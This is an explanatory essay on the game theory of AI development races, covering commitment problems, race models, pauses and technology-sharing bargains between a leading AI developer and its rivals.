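# How a leading AI developer can win its rivals' agreement to shared safety rules

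## The leader, its rivals and what happens without an agreement

Companies and governments compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some of what they build could harm people who had no part in building it. Shared safety rules are one way to reduce that danger. The rules might require developers to test every model before release, admit outside inspectors, or avoid a line of research until someone knows how to pursue it safely. No world authority can impose such rules on everyone, so they depend on the developers' consent. The developers are not in equal positions, because one of them is usually ahead.

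The *leader* is the developer or state with the most advanced AI technology. A *laggard* is a rival that trails the leader but could still race to catch up, and the *lead*, or gap, is the distance between them. Some research on this problem is about companies and some is about states. Most of the logic applies to both, with the large exception that companies can sign contracts a court will enforce and rival great powers mostly cannot.

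The leader has to care about a laggard's conduct because of *shared risk*, a danger that one party creates and the others also bear. If a laggard rushes out a system that nobody can control, the leader suffers too, however careful its own engineers were. Both therefore gain from rules that bind everyone, but the laggard also worries that rules adopted today will preserve the current ranking.

A laggard will sign an agreement only if it considers the agreement worth at least as much as its *outside option*, meaning what it expects to get if it refuses or later leaves. Suppose a laggard thinks it has a one-in-five chance of overtaking the leader, and that the rules would end that chance. It will sign only if it values the added safety at least as much as that chance, or if the leader makes up the difference with a *side payment*, which is money, a share of profits or some other benefit given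 in return for signing. A promised benefit adds very little to the agreement's value for a laggard that doesn't believe the promise.

After signing, each party faces the same comparison again whenever it could quit. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution*, a game-theoretic study of technology races, describes an example in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When the prize is large, this works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

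### Four kinds of commitment

When an agreement does not enforce itself, someone has to make a *commitment*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, defines this as binding oneself to a course of action so that abandoning it becomes impossible or would leave one worse off. A commitment is *credible* if others believe the actor will follow through. If a company binds itself in a way its rivals cannot observe, it has made a commitment but not a credible one, and the rivals have no reason to behave differently.

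*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. It also distinguishes unconditional commitments, which hold whatever happens, from conditional ones, which depend on what others do.

A leader that publishes its safety-testing tools for anyone to use makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment, because it cannot take the tools back. Unilateral, conditional commitments are harder to construct. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes one in which a future AI agent that develops AI or runs an AI company could bind itself not to build systems beyond certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. Multilateral commitments are usually contracts. Three companies make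 a multilateral, unconditional commitment if they contract to give one inspector access to all their training runs, whatever happens. The commitment is conditional if the contract caps the size of their training runs and frees all three from the cap once the inspector finds a breach.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the condition matters so much. Two developers each choose between careful and fast work. Each does better by working fast, whatever the other does, yet both would rather both be careful than both be fast. More information does not help, because neither is mistaken about anything. If one developer promises to be careful unconditionally, its rival works fast and wins. But suppose it can bind itself to be careful if and only if its rival is. The rival must then choose between both being careful and both being fast, and it chooses to be careful. Several such commitments can add up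 to a joint one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites the US states that have pledged their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states make the same pledge. AI developers could adopt a safety rule the same way.

The power to commit also carries risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that an actor able to make credible promises can often make credible threats. An actor that commits rigidly to cooperation is also open to exploitation by rivals who stay flexible. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system, Perimeter, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Perimeter made the deterrent more credible but left little chance to stop a launch once something had triggered the system.

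### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of the outside option, which is what happens if developers reach no agreement. Later models still build on it. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI (TAI), the breakthrough that ends the race and gives its first owner a lasting advantage. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

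A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the runner-up must drop its own safety below *s* − Δ. It then succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and success is worth 1 to it. If it stays back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so that ratio is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

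Suppose the leader has capability 0.9, the laggard has capability 0.7 and the enmity is 0.8. If the leader took complete precautions, the laggard could win by setting its own safety just under 0.8. Its payoff would be almost 0.8, compared with 0.2 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.25, which is its lead divided by the enmity (0.2/0.8). The laggard would then have to set its safety below 0.05 to win, and its payoff would be no better than the 0.05 it gets by letting the leader win. The leader wins, and the risk of disaster is 75%. The table gives that risk for other leads.

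| Lead (Δ) | Disaster risk at enmity 0.8 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only in passing, but their payoffs show how much one would be worth. If both parties took complete precautions, the leader would still win and nobody would run any risk. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.25 under racing to 1, and the laggard's from 0.05 to 0.2, so the laggard ought to sign. But once the leader was taking complete precautions, a laggard that secretly cut its own would win and collect almost 0.8. If these payoffs could be transferred like money, a side payment of 0.6 would remove the temptation and leave the leader with 0.4, which is still more than it gets from racing. However, the leader would pay this out of its winnings after the race, when it no longer needed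 anything from the laggard.

More competitors and more enmity raise the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a formula that, with two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and a µ of 1, puts the risk at 59%, averaged across all the leads that chance might produce. With five teams, the risk rises to 79%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to 35%. The three authors were surprised to find that ignorance also lowers the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the 59% falls to 37.5%, because no team can tell how far it must cut safety to win.

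These percentages are useful for showing the direction of an effect, but not much more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so even a slight advantage in speed can decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) varies how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning, with Armstrong's model as the extreme case, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more.

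### When a laggard gambles

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead makes the leader safer, and the laggard never deploys anything. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the laggard act, which complicates this result. Its players are two states, each with a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 that may rise with time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A state's payoff is 0 for victory, −*e* for defeat and −1 for disaster, where *e* is again enmity. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than see a disaster.

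When hostility is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close in capability, it deploys the technology early despite the danger.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice, which leaves out the hope of catching up, shows why it gambles only when both its enmity and its capability are high enough. Suppose the leader will win if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 20% chance of victory and a 10% chance of causing disaster, and otherwise the leader wins. At an enmity of 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and gambling −0.73, so the laggard gambles. At an enmity of 0.3, waiting is worth −0.3 and gambling −0.31, so it waits. If enmity is 0.9 but the chance of victory is only 1%, gambling is worth −0.901, and the laggard again waits. High enmity makes defeat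 nearly as bad as disaster, so the laggard has little to lose, and capability gives the gamble a chance of success. In the full model, more of one can make up for less of the other, but each has a minimum below which the laggard holds back.

The shared risk can therefore fall when a hostile and capable laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader also has reason to worry before the laggard does anything. Stafford and colleagues find that a leader facing such a rival sometimes deploys early itself, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. The most dangerous laggard to leave out of an agreement is therefore one that would do fairly well without it, and the leader will have to offer it a lot to join.

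Safety research that makes the most powerful version somewhat safer may not reduce the overall risk, because states that had held back may then decide to use it. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage when each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17%. Just above that level, an equilibrium becomes possible in which the laggard holds back, and the overall risk drops. Stafford and colleagues consider only the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so the risk could be higher than they predict if states coordinate badly.

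People in a laboratory game behave a little like these states. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also built up a private risk of a setback, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants played Unsafe about as often with a 90% cap as with a 60% cap, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch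 to Unsafe than those who were ahead.

The second pattern is fragile, since it is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer would put everyone at risk. The result is consistent with the idea of the desperate laggard but supports it only weakly.

### The argument that self-interest is enough

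Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a state may, for purely selfish reasons, pause development of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant mental work). They are responding to critics of a moratorium, who say no state will stop because its rival would then pull ahead. Their preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, has not been peer reviewed.

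In their model, two states each decide whether to race or to pause. A state that races improves its odds of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* may be far greater than 1. This last assumption is the important one because it allows a catastrophe to be worse than any defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than the most hated rival's victory.

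If the leader pauses, the laggard prefers to pause as well once

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *P* − 1,

where *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Set *W* at 1, so that the winner takes all, and σ at 0.1. Between equals *P* is one half, and each state will pause if the other does once a catastrophe costs about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth. Only above about 8.9 will a state pause even while its rival races. In the wide range between those values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and trust decides which of them happens.

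If one state has a lead of 0.2, *P* is 88%. Both states race below a cost of about 1.4, and both pause above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard takes the opportunity to race past it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader is therefore willing to pause at a lower cost than the laggard, and in this range it would have to offer the laggard something to pause too.

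Self-interest will therefore produce a moratorium if states expect to lose several times as much from a catastrophe as they would gain from supremacy. A smaller winner's advantage helps, and so does more uncertainty. With σ at 0.2, the two thresholds for equals fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If racing carried a risk of 5% instead of the assumed 15%, the loss at which equals could first sustain a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

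Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the costs this way. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. I think a finance ministry would find this evidence thin.

Letters, polls and declarations show concern, but a government can be concerned about a catastrophe without judging it several times as bad as supremacy would be good. The authors concede that competition still dominates. They also consider self-interest necessary but not sufficient for a moratorium, since states would still need a way to verify that the other side had stopped. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

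### How large the lead is in 2026

All of these results depend on the size of the lead, and in 2026 the leads between companies are short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines measures of a model's performance into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its figures to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. The uncertainty around each score runs from about 158 to about 170, so either model could be ahead. Google's best model scored 155.1 and Alibaba's scored 153.2. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's lead was about a week over Anthropic and about five months over Google.

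Leads are also short. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, but the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the trend rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months, not four, so any lead expressed in months is approximate. The gap between the United States and China is wider and steadier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

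Human judges rate the companies' models even closer together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings from people who compare models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). If the points work like chess ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that judges prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

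On this evidence, no single developer is dominant. The United States has a better claim to being the leader than any company in it. A company a few months behind has a real prospect of catching up as discoveries spread, so it will demand more in return for agreeing to shared rules. The leading company could itself be behind after the next round of releases, which gives it a selfish reason to accept rules that treat laggards decently. However, these rankings include only models with published results. A developer that keeps its strongest system in-house may be further ahead than its rivals can tell, and they have to decide whether to sign without knowing how far ahead it is.

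## Why neither side can trust the other's promise

Both sides lose something in a war, so both could gain by agreeing beforehand to roughly the division that the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational governments from making such deals. One reason he gave is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to misrepresent them. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

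A commitment problem can arise even when neither side is malicious or misunderstands the other. In Fearon's argument, each government knows exactly what the other wants, and both would prefer to avoid war. They cannot trust each other because power is about to shift, and the side that gains power will be able to demand more than it promised to accept.

Fearon wrote about states, but his argument also applies to companies when no court can enforce their bargain. In an AI race, the leader can be the rising side even though it is already ahead, because each month that the laggard holds back and the leader does not makes it harder for the laggard to catch up. In that case, the laggard's bargaining position is strongest now. Racing is the equivalent of attacking, and is similarly wasteful because both developers run a risk of disaster that an agreement could reduce.

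### How a worthwhile deal falls apart

In Fearon's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or fights a war whose winner keeps the whole benefit for good. The rising state would win with probability *p*₁ today and with a higher probability, *p*₂, from the next period on. War costs the declining state *c*, and the discount factor δ is today's value of receiving 1 a period from now. The declining state attacks immediately if

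δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Suppose the two states are equally strong today, the rising state's chance of victory will soon be 70%, δ is 0.9 and war costs the declining state 2. The whole stream of benefits is worth 10. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect half of that minus the cost of war, or 3. If it waits, it will get at most 1.9. Even if the rising state lets it have everything this period, the rising state will demand 90% in every later period, because the declining state would rather accept 10% than fight at those odds. Both states would prefer a permanent division that gave the declining state 35%, which would be worth 3.5 to it and 6.5 to the rising state. But the declining state attacks because the rising state has no way to bind itself to that division.

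The declining state in this example attacks because of the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be invaded. It also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next period rather than accept a bad division, the rising state would have to keep offering a good one, and neither would need to fight now. But once its odds of winning have worsened, the declining state will prefer the bad division to a war, and the rising state knows this.

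Fearon sees some of this problem in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, partly because a stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims that the problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

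Powell (2006) generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Each side can secure a certain payoff by force, and the *bargaining surplus* is the total to be divided minus both payoffs, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. A side that is temporarily weak can offer its rival at most everything it has today, plus whatever it will still have reason to give once it is strong. If power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus in a single period, that offer is worth less than what the rival can take by force now.

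For a race, a simplified version of the condition is that a deal fails when

*V*(now) − δ*V*(later) > *T*,

where *V*(now) and *V*(later) are the values to the laggard of racing now and of racing later, and *T* is the most the leader can hand over today.

Suppose, for example, that racing now is worth 40 to the laggard, but racing next year is worth only 5 because by then it will have fallen too far behind. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's option is worth 4.5 today, so the laggard needs 35.5 up front to hold back. If the leader can hand over only 20, they won't reach a deal.

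The leader might offer 20 now and the rest in instalments. But next year a payment worth 5 will be enough to keep the laggard out of the race, so the leader will have no reason to pay more. The laggard can work this out today, so it values the promised instalments at 5, however large they are. A laggard that bargains hard might get more, up to 12 if its entry next year would cost the leader that much. But even if it were sure of getting all 12, it would need 29.2 up front.

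More money doesn't solve the problem either. Even if the leader finds 35.5 and pays it as a lump sum at the start of the year, the laggard can take the money and race anyway, for a total of 75.5. If the leader pays at the end of the year instead, it will owe 35.5 to a rival whose threat is by then worth only 5, so it will have little reason to pay. For these reasons, *The IAEA Solution* treats payments between states as a weaker basis for an agreement than shared technology.

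A court could solve much of this problem for two companies in the same country by enforcing a contract that obliges the leader to pay every instalment and the laggard to return the money if it races. The example applies fully to rival states, and to companies whose governments would not enforce each other's court judgments.

### Three fears

The laggard in the example fears abandonment. It expects the leader to stop paying it, or sharing with it, once it is no longer a threat. The laggard can estimate the value of the benefits it would lose.

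The laggard may also fear that the leader will dominate it after reaching transformative AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this fear between states, asking how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not *trample* them, meaning use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI could give a country so much power, because the country would also have to protect itself from retaliation. However, a rival government that believes in the danger might start a war to prevent it, or develop its own AI more recklessly to keep up.

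Patell and Guest give two reasons why reassurance is difficult. The *power shift problem* is that a country's behaviour today reveals little about what it would do if nobody could restrain it. A financial penalty that looks huge now might also be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people who hold it. Fearon's model leaves this out because it assumes that states' goals stay the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, cites President Trump's rescission of President Biden's executive order on AI as an example of one administration abandoning what the last one set up.

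A company that promises restraint also cannot bind its government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to American state power. A foreign laggard might therefore believe an American company's promise and still refuse to rely on it.

Paying rivals does little to ease their fear of domination, because a leader powerful enough to dominate them could also take the money back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race to superintelligence, claims more broadly that no realistic commitment between states could change their calculations when survival is at stake.

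The leader, in turn, fears that the laggard will overtake it while it holds back. Fearon describes a similar concern in 1939, when the Soviet Union wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries fought a damaging war. A pause could weaken a leader in the same way. OpenAI's lead over Google in mid-2026 was only about five months, so if OpenAI had paused for six months and Google had not, OpenAI would have fallen behind and lost some of its influence over the next set of rules.

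In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this cost of restraint for two competing firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a constant rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. In the cooperative equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then stops until either safety research or the laggard catches up. The laggard keeps racing while it is behind, so both firms hold back only when they are level.

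In that equilibrium, the leader slows down without any promise from the laggard, but it may lose its whole lead. To keep its position, the leader needs the laggard to slow down too, and needs to know that the laggard has. Inspections could confirm this, but they could also expose the secrets that keep the leader ahead.

### When promises become easier to believe

The argument depends on a large and sudden shift in power. Suppose the value of racing in the invented example fell by 5 a year, from 40 to 35 and then to 30, instead of collapsing to 5 after one year. The laggard would need 8.5 for the first year, 8 for the second, and so on down to 5 for the eighth. Together these payments would still be worth 40 today, but none would exceed the 20 that the leader can afford. The leader could also pay at the end of each year. If it missed a payment, it would set off the race it had been paying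 to prevent, because the laggard would have lost little by waiting and could still race.

In Powell's model, if a war would destroy a fifth of what the states are fighting over, very patient states fight when one side's chance of victory is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points in one period. If a war would destroy only a tenth, a jump of about 11 points is enough. Powell also discusses a later model by Fearon in which one state demands territory bit by bit. Each concession changes the military balance only slightly, and the two never fight. The state making the concessions still does not do well, because its rival always demands as much as it can without provoking a war. A laggard could likewise avoid a race and still end up with very little.

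Shifts this large may be unusual. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large, rapid economic shifts between states exceedingly rare. Anyone who applies Fearon's argument to AI therefore has to explain why AI would shift power faster than ordinary economic growth has.

Uncertainty about the lead can help an agreement. In the invented example, suppose the laggard thinks racing next year is equally likely to still be worth 40 or to be worth only 5. The option to race next year is then worth 22.5 on average, so the laggard needs only 19.75 to hold back this year, which the leader is just able to offer. The agreement may last only a year, since the laggard could still decide to race if its prospects hold up.

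Patell and Guest make a similar point about domination. A rival government may doubt that AI can deliver decisive power, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. A rival that puts these probabilities at 50%, 50% and 20% sees a 5% chance of being trampled, so a modest reassurance might keep it from starting a war. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

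But uncertainty also brings back Fearon's other cause of war, secrecy. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia believed. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI leader that wants to prove how far ahead it is faces much the same difficulty. It could claim a large lead whether or not it had one, and proving the lead might teach its rivals how to catch up.

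According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and so raise the risk of disaster. One that learns it is far behind may give up and let its rival win, which lowers the risk. A developer with a small lead therefore has reason to exaggerate it, so a trailing rival has reason to doubt even a truthful claim.

Danger to the racers themselves helps more reliably. In the invented example, if the laggard valued racing now at 20 instead of 40 because it took the risk of disaster seriously, it would need only 15.5 up front. If it considered racing worse than holding back, it wouldn't need any payment. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is like this last case, and that each state would prefer to cooperate as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists call this situation a *trust dilemma*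 or stag hunt. Fearon doubted that it could cause a war, because he thought two states that both wanted to cooperate, and needed only to coordinate, could solve the problem by talking.

Fudenberg and Koh examine the cases between these extremes. Suppose two equally advanced firms are at the limit of what is safe. Full-speed development by both would raise their profits by 10% a year, but safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can, so staying within the limit halves that growth. Both firms prefer joint restraint to a joint race if the danger of racing is equivalent to a constant disaster rate of at least 5% a year.

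Two firms that both prefer joint restraint may still fail to sustain it, because each might do even better by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when it is high. In the middle range, either can happen, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

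The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier. But the main results assume that each firm can see how advanced the other is, and restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival can respond. The model also assumes that both firms face the same danger and know how large it is. A real leader and laggard might disagree about its size, and a laggard that thinks the warnings are exaggerated will act as though the danger were low.

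### What a reputation is worth

A leader that cheats one laggard may suffer for it in its other dealings. In the invented example, suppose the leader pays 20 this year and promises another 22.2 next year, when it expects to be richer. The two payments together are worth 40 today, so the laggard would accept them if it believed the promise. Next year the leader could get away with paying 5 and save about 17. It will keep its promise if breaking it would cost more than 17 in lost contracts, lost allies or harder bargaining with others.

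The laggard has a reputation to protect as well. If it took a lump sum and raced anyway, nobody would be likely to offer it another. This could deter it if the prize for racing is modest, but not if winning would make all later deals unnecessary.

Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone can make promises between states credible. Voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country benefits. Other governments can punish it only through their future dealings with it, and a country with overwhelming power may no longer care about those. Such a country would still have some reason to keep its promise, because leading a prosperous world might be more attractive than ruling a hostile one, but Patell and Guest think this is probably too weak a reason to make the promise credible.

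Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. How often they expect to meet makes no difference, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate. Reputation can therefore do more to prevent abandonment than domination, and it is most effective while the leader still needs other people. A company is probably easier to hold to its word than a superpower, because however far ahead it gets, it will need customers, suppliers and the tolerance of its own government for some time.

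Concern for reputation can also hinder an agreement. Fearon observes that governments sometimes fight when they could have settled, because a concession in one dispute would encourage others to make demands of them. A leader with five laggards to win over might refuse fair terms to one of them if it expected the other four to learn of the deal and demand more.

### Whether AI that does AI research speeds up the shift

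AI that can help build better AI is the main reason to expect a larger and faster shift than ordinary economic growth produces. Patell and Guest raise the possibility that a small lead could compound into a much larger one, because the leader would have better AI for its research.

The shift could speed up even if the lead in months never changed. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a laggard three months behind trails by 3.5 points. If automated research made both developers progress four times as fast, a three-month lag would equal 14 points, more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Alibaba's in June 2026. The effect of a 14-point gap is unknown, but if a laggard's prospects depend on the difference in ability, they could collapse while it remained three months behind.

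Developers' leads have been short in Epoch AI's figures up to mid-2026, which do not suggest that one developer is pulling away from the others. If small leads were already compounding strongly, a company that got ahead should have stayed ahead. The gap between American and Chinese models has lasted longer, but it is not clearly growing.

However, these figures leave out the systems that a developer keeps for its own research, where compounding would show up first. They also cover only the past, while the laggard has to judge what racing will be worth next year. A laggard that expects research to accelerate soon has more reason to race now, even if it hasn't accelerated yet.

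*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative forum post, accepts that faster change worsens commitment problems but argues that it also gives everyone more reason to negotiate. It suggests that AI systems might eventually enforce agreements between great powers, for example by controlling weapons under fixed rules that both sides can trust. One reader objected that the outcome depends on whether AI improves coordination faster than it increases the danger that one side takes everything. No measurements exist to settle that question, and the leader and laggard of 2026 have to bargain without an AI enforcer.

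The leader has some control over how fast power shifts. In Fearon's model, a rising state can benefit from limiting its new strength, or from transferring some sources of that strength to the declining state, because this may keep the declining state from attacking. European powers did something similar when they gained territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. For an AI leader, the nearest equivalent is to give the laggard some of its own technology.

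## Sharing technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a July 2022 working draft, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a *technology-sharing bargain* between two states, in which the leader shares discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects them to check that they are not building bombs.

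The laggard in this model doesn't have to trust the leader's good intentions, because the leader knows that the laggard stays close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

### The rules of the model

Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the gap is the difference between the two stocks. In the basic version, both states can see everything that happens. Each period has four steps:

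1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. With probability φ, its research also causes a failure, such as an accident with a newly deployed system. Every failure costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
3. The states find out whether either of them has reached transformative AI (TAI). Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge TAI requires, but each discovery that advances the frontier has a probability θ of producing it.
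4. The state with more knowledge decides how many units to give the other. The recipient can use them without any risk of failure, because the leader has already tested them.

A unit of knowledge is worth α per period to a state that has it to itself, and α/2 to each state if both have it. The leader therefore loses half of a unit's value by sharing it. The first state to reach TAI gains τ in every later period and the other loses κ. Neither state makes any decisions after that.

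Without an agreement, the states usually race. If discoveries are valuable enough, both keep racing until one reaches TAI. Otherwise, a state drops out once it falls too far behind.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of technology, so both stocks grow by one and the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, which produces TAI. If the leader fails to share after any earlier discovery, or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good. Game theorists call this threat a *grim trigger*.

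The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI (TAI) first. Both also suffer fewer failures, because there is one research programme instead of two.

The bargain is self-enforcing because the gap stays constant. A laggard that receives one unit for every unit the leader discovers stays equally close to the leader, so its threat to race keeps its value and the leader still has a reason to share. Instalments of money failed in the earlier example because that threat lost most of its value within a year. Stafford and Trager find cases in which sharing works but payments fail because the gap widens while the leader pays.

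The paper does not work out how real states would measure a unit of knowledge, but it suggests that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose a list of milestones on a schedule.

### How the size of the gap matters

Stafford and Trager find that a race is least likely when the leader is far ahead, but only if discoveries short of TAI are worth little. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and it can happen in two ways. A distant laggard may drop out without any deal because it has almost no chance of winning and research is no longer worthwhile. Or it may be willing to continue, but its failures would harm the leader so much that the leader shares technology to prevent them.

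When ordinary discoveries are worth more, a laggard does research however far behind it is. A leader that is far ahead has little fear of being overtaken, so it would rather keep its discoveries to itself and put up with the race. The two can then make a deal only if the gap is small enough to worry the leader and large enough to discourage the laggard. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and find it when discoveries come often, any single discovery is unlikely to produce TAI, and a lot depends on who develops TAI first. If ordinary discoveries are more valuable still, the two can't make a deal whatever the gap.

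The paper illustrates the effect with a discount factor of 0.95, a discovery probability of 0.4 and a TAI probability of 0.1. The expected loss from failures is 0.25 per research programme per period, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9, the prize for reaching TAI first is 1 and the loss for coming second is 4.

At this discount factor, a benefit of 1 in every period from the next one on is worth 19 today. Sharing a unit reduces the leader's benefits by 0.45 per period, a loss worth 8.55 today. In return, the leader avoids a race. The table shows the model's payoffs for these numbers, where zero means that a state just keeps the benefits of its present knowledge.

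| Gap | Laggard's payoff from the deal | Laggard's payoff from racing | Leader's cost of sharing one unit | Leader's gain from avoiding a race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 8.55 | 11.66 | Laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 8.55 | 9.35 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.55 | 8.05 | Leader stops sharing |

The deal has a negative payoff for the laggard because the leader will reach TAI, after 25 periods on average, and the laggard will then lose 4 per period. At a gap of 1, the laggard prefers a race because it has a good enough chance of escaping that loss, but at a gap of 2 it prefers to take the shared knowledge. The leader gains less from avoiding a race as the gap grows, and at a gap of 3 or more it gains less than it loses by sharing.

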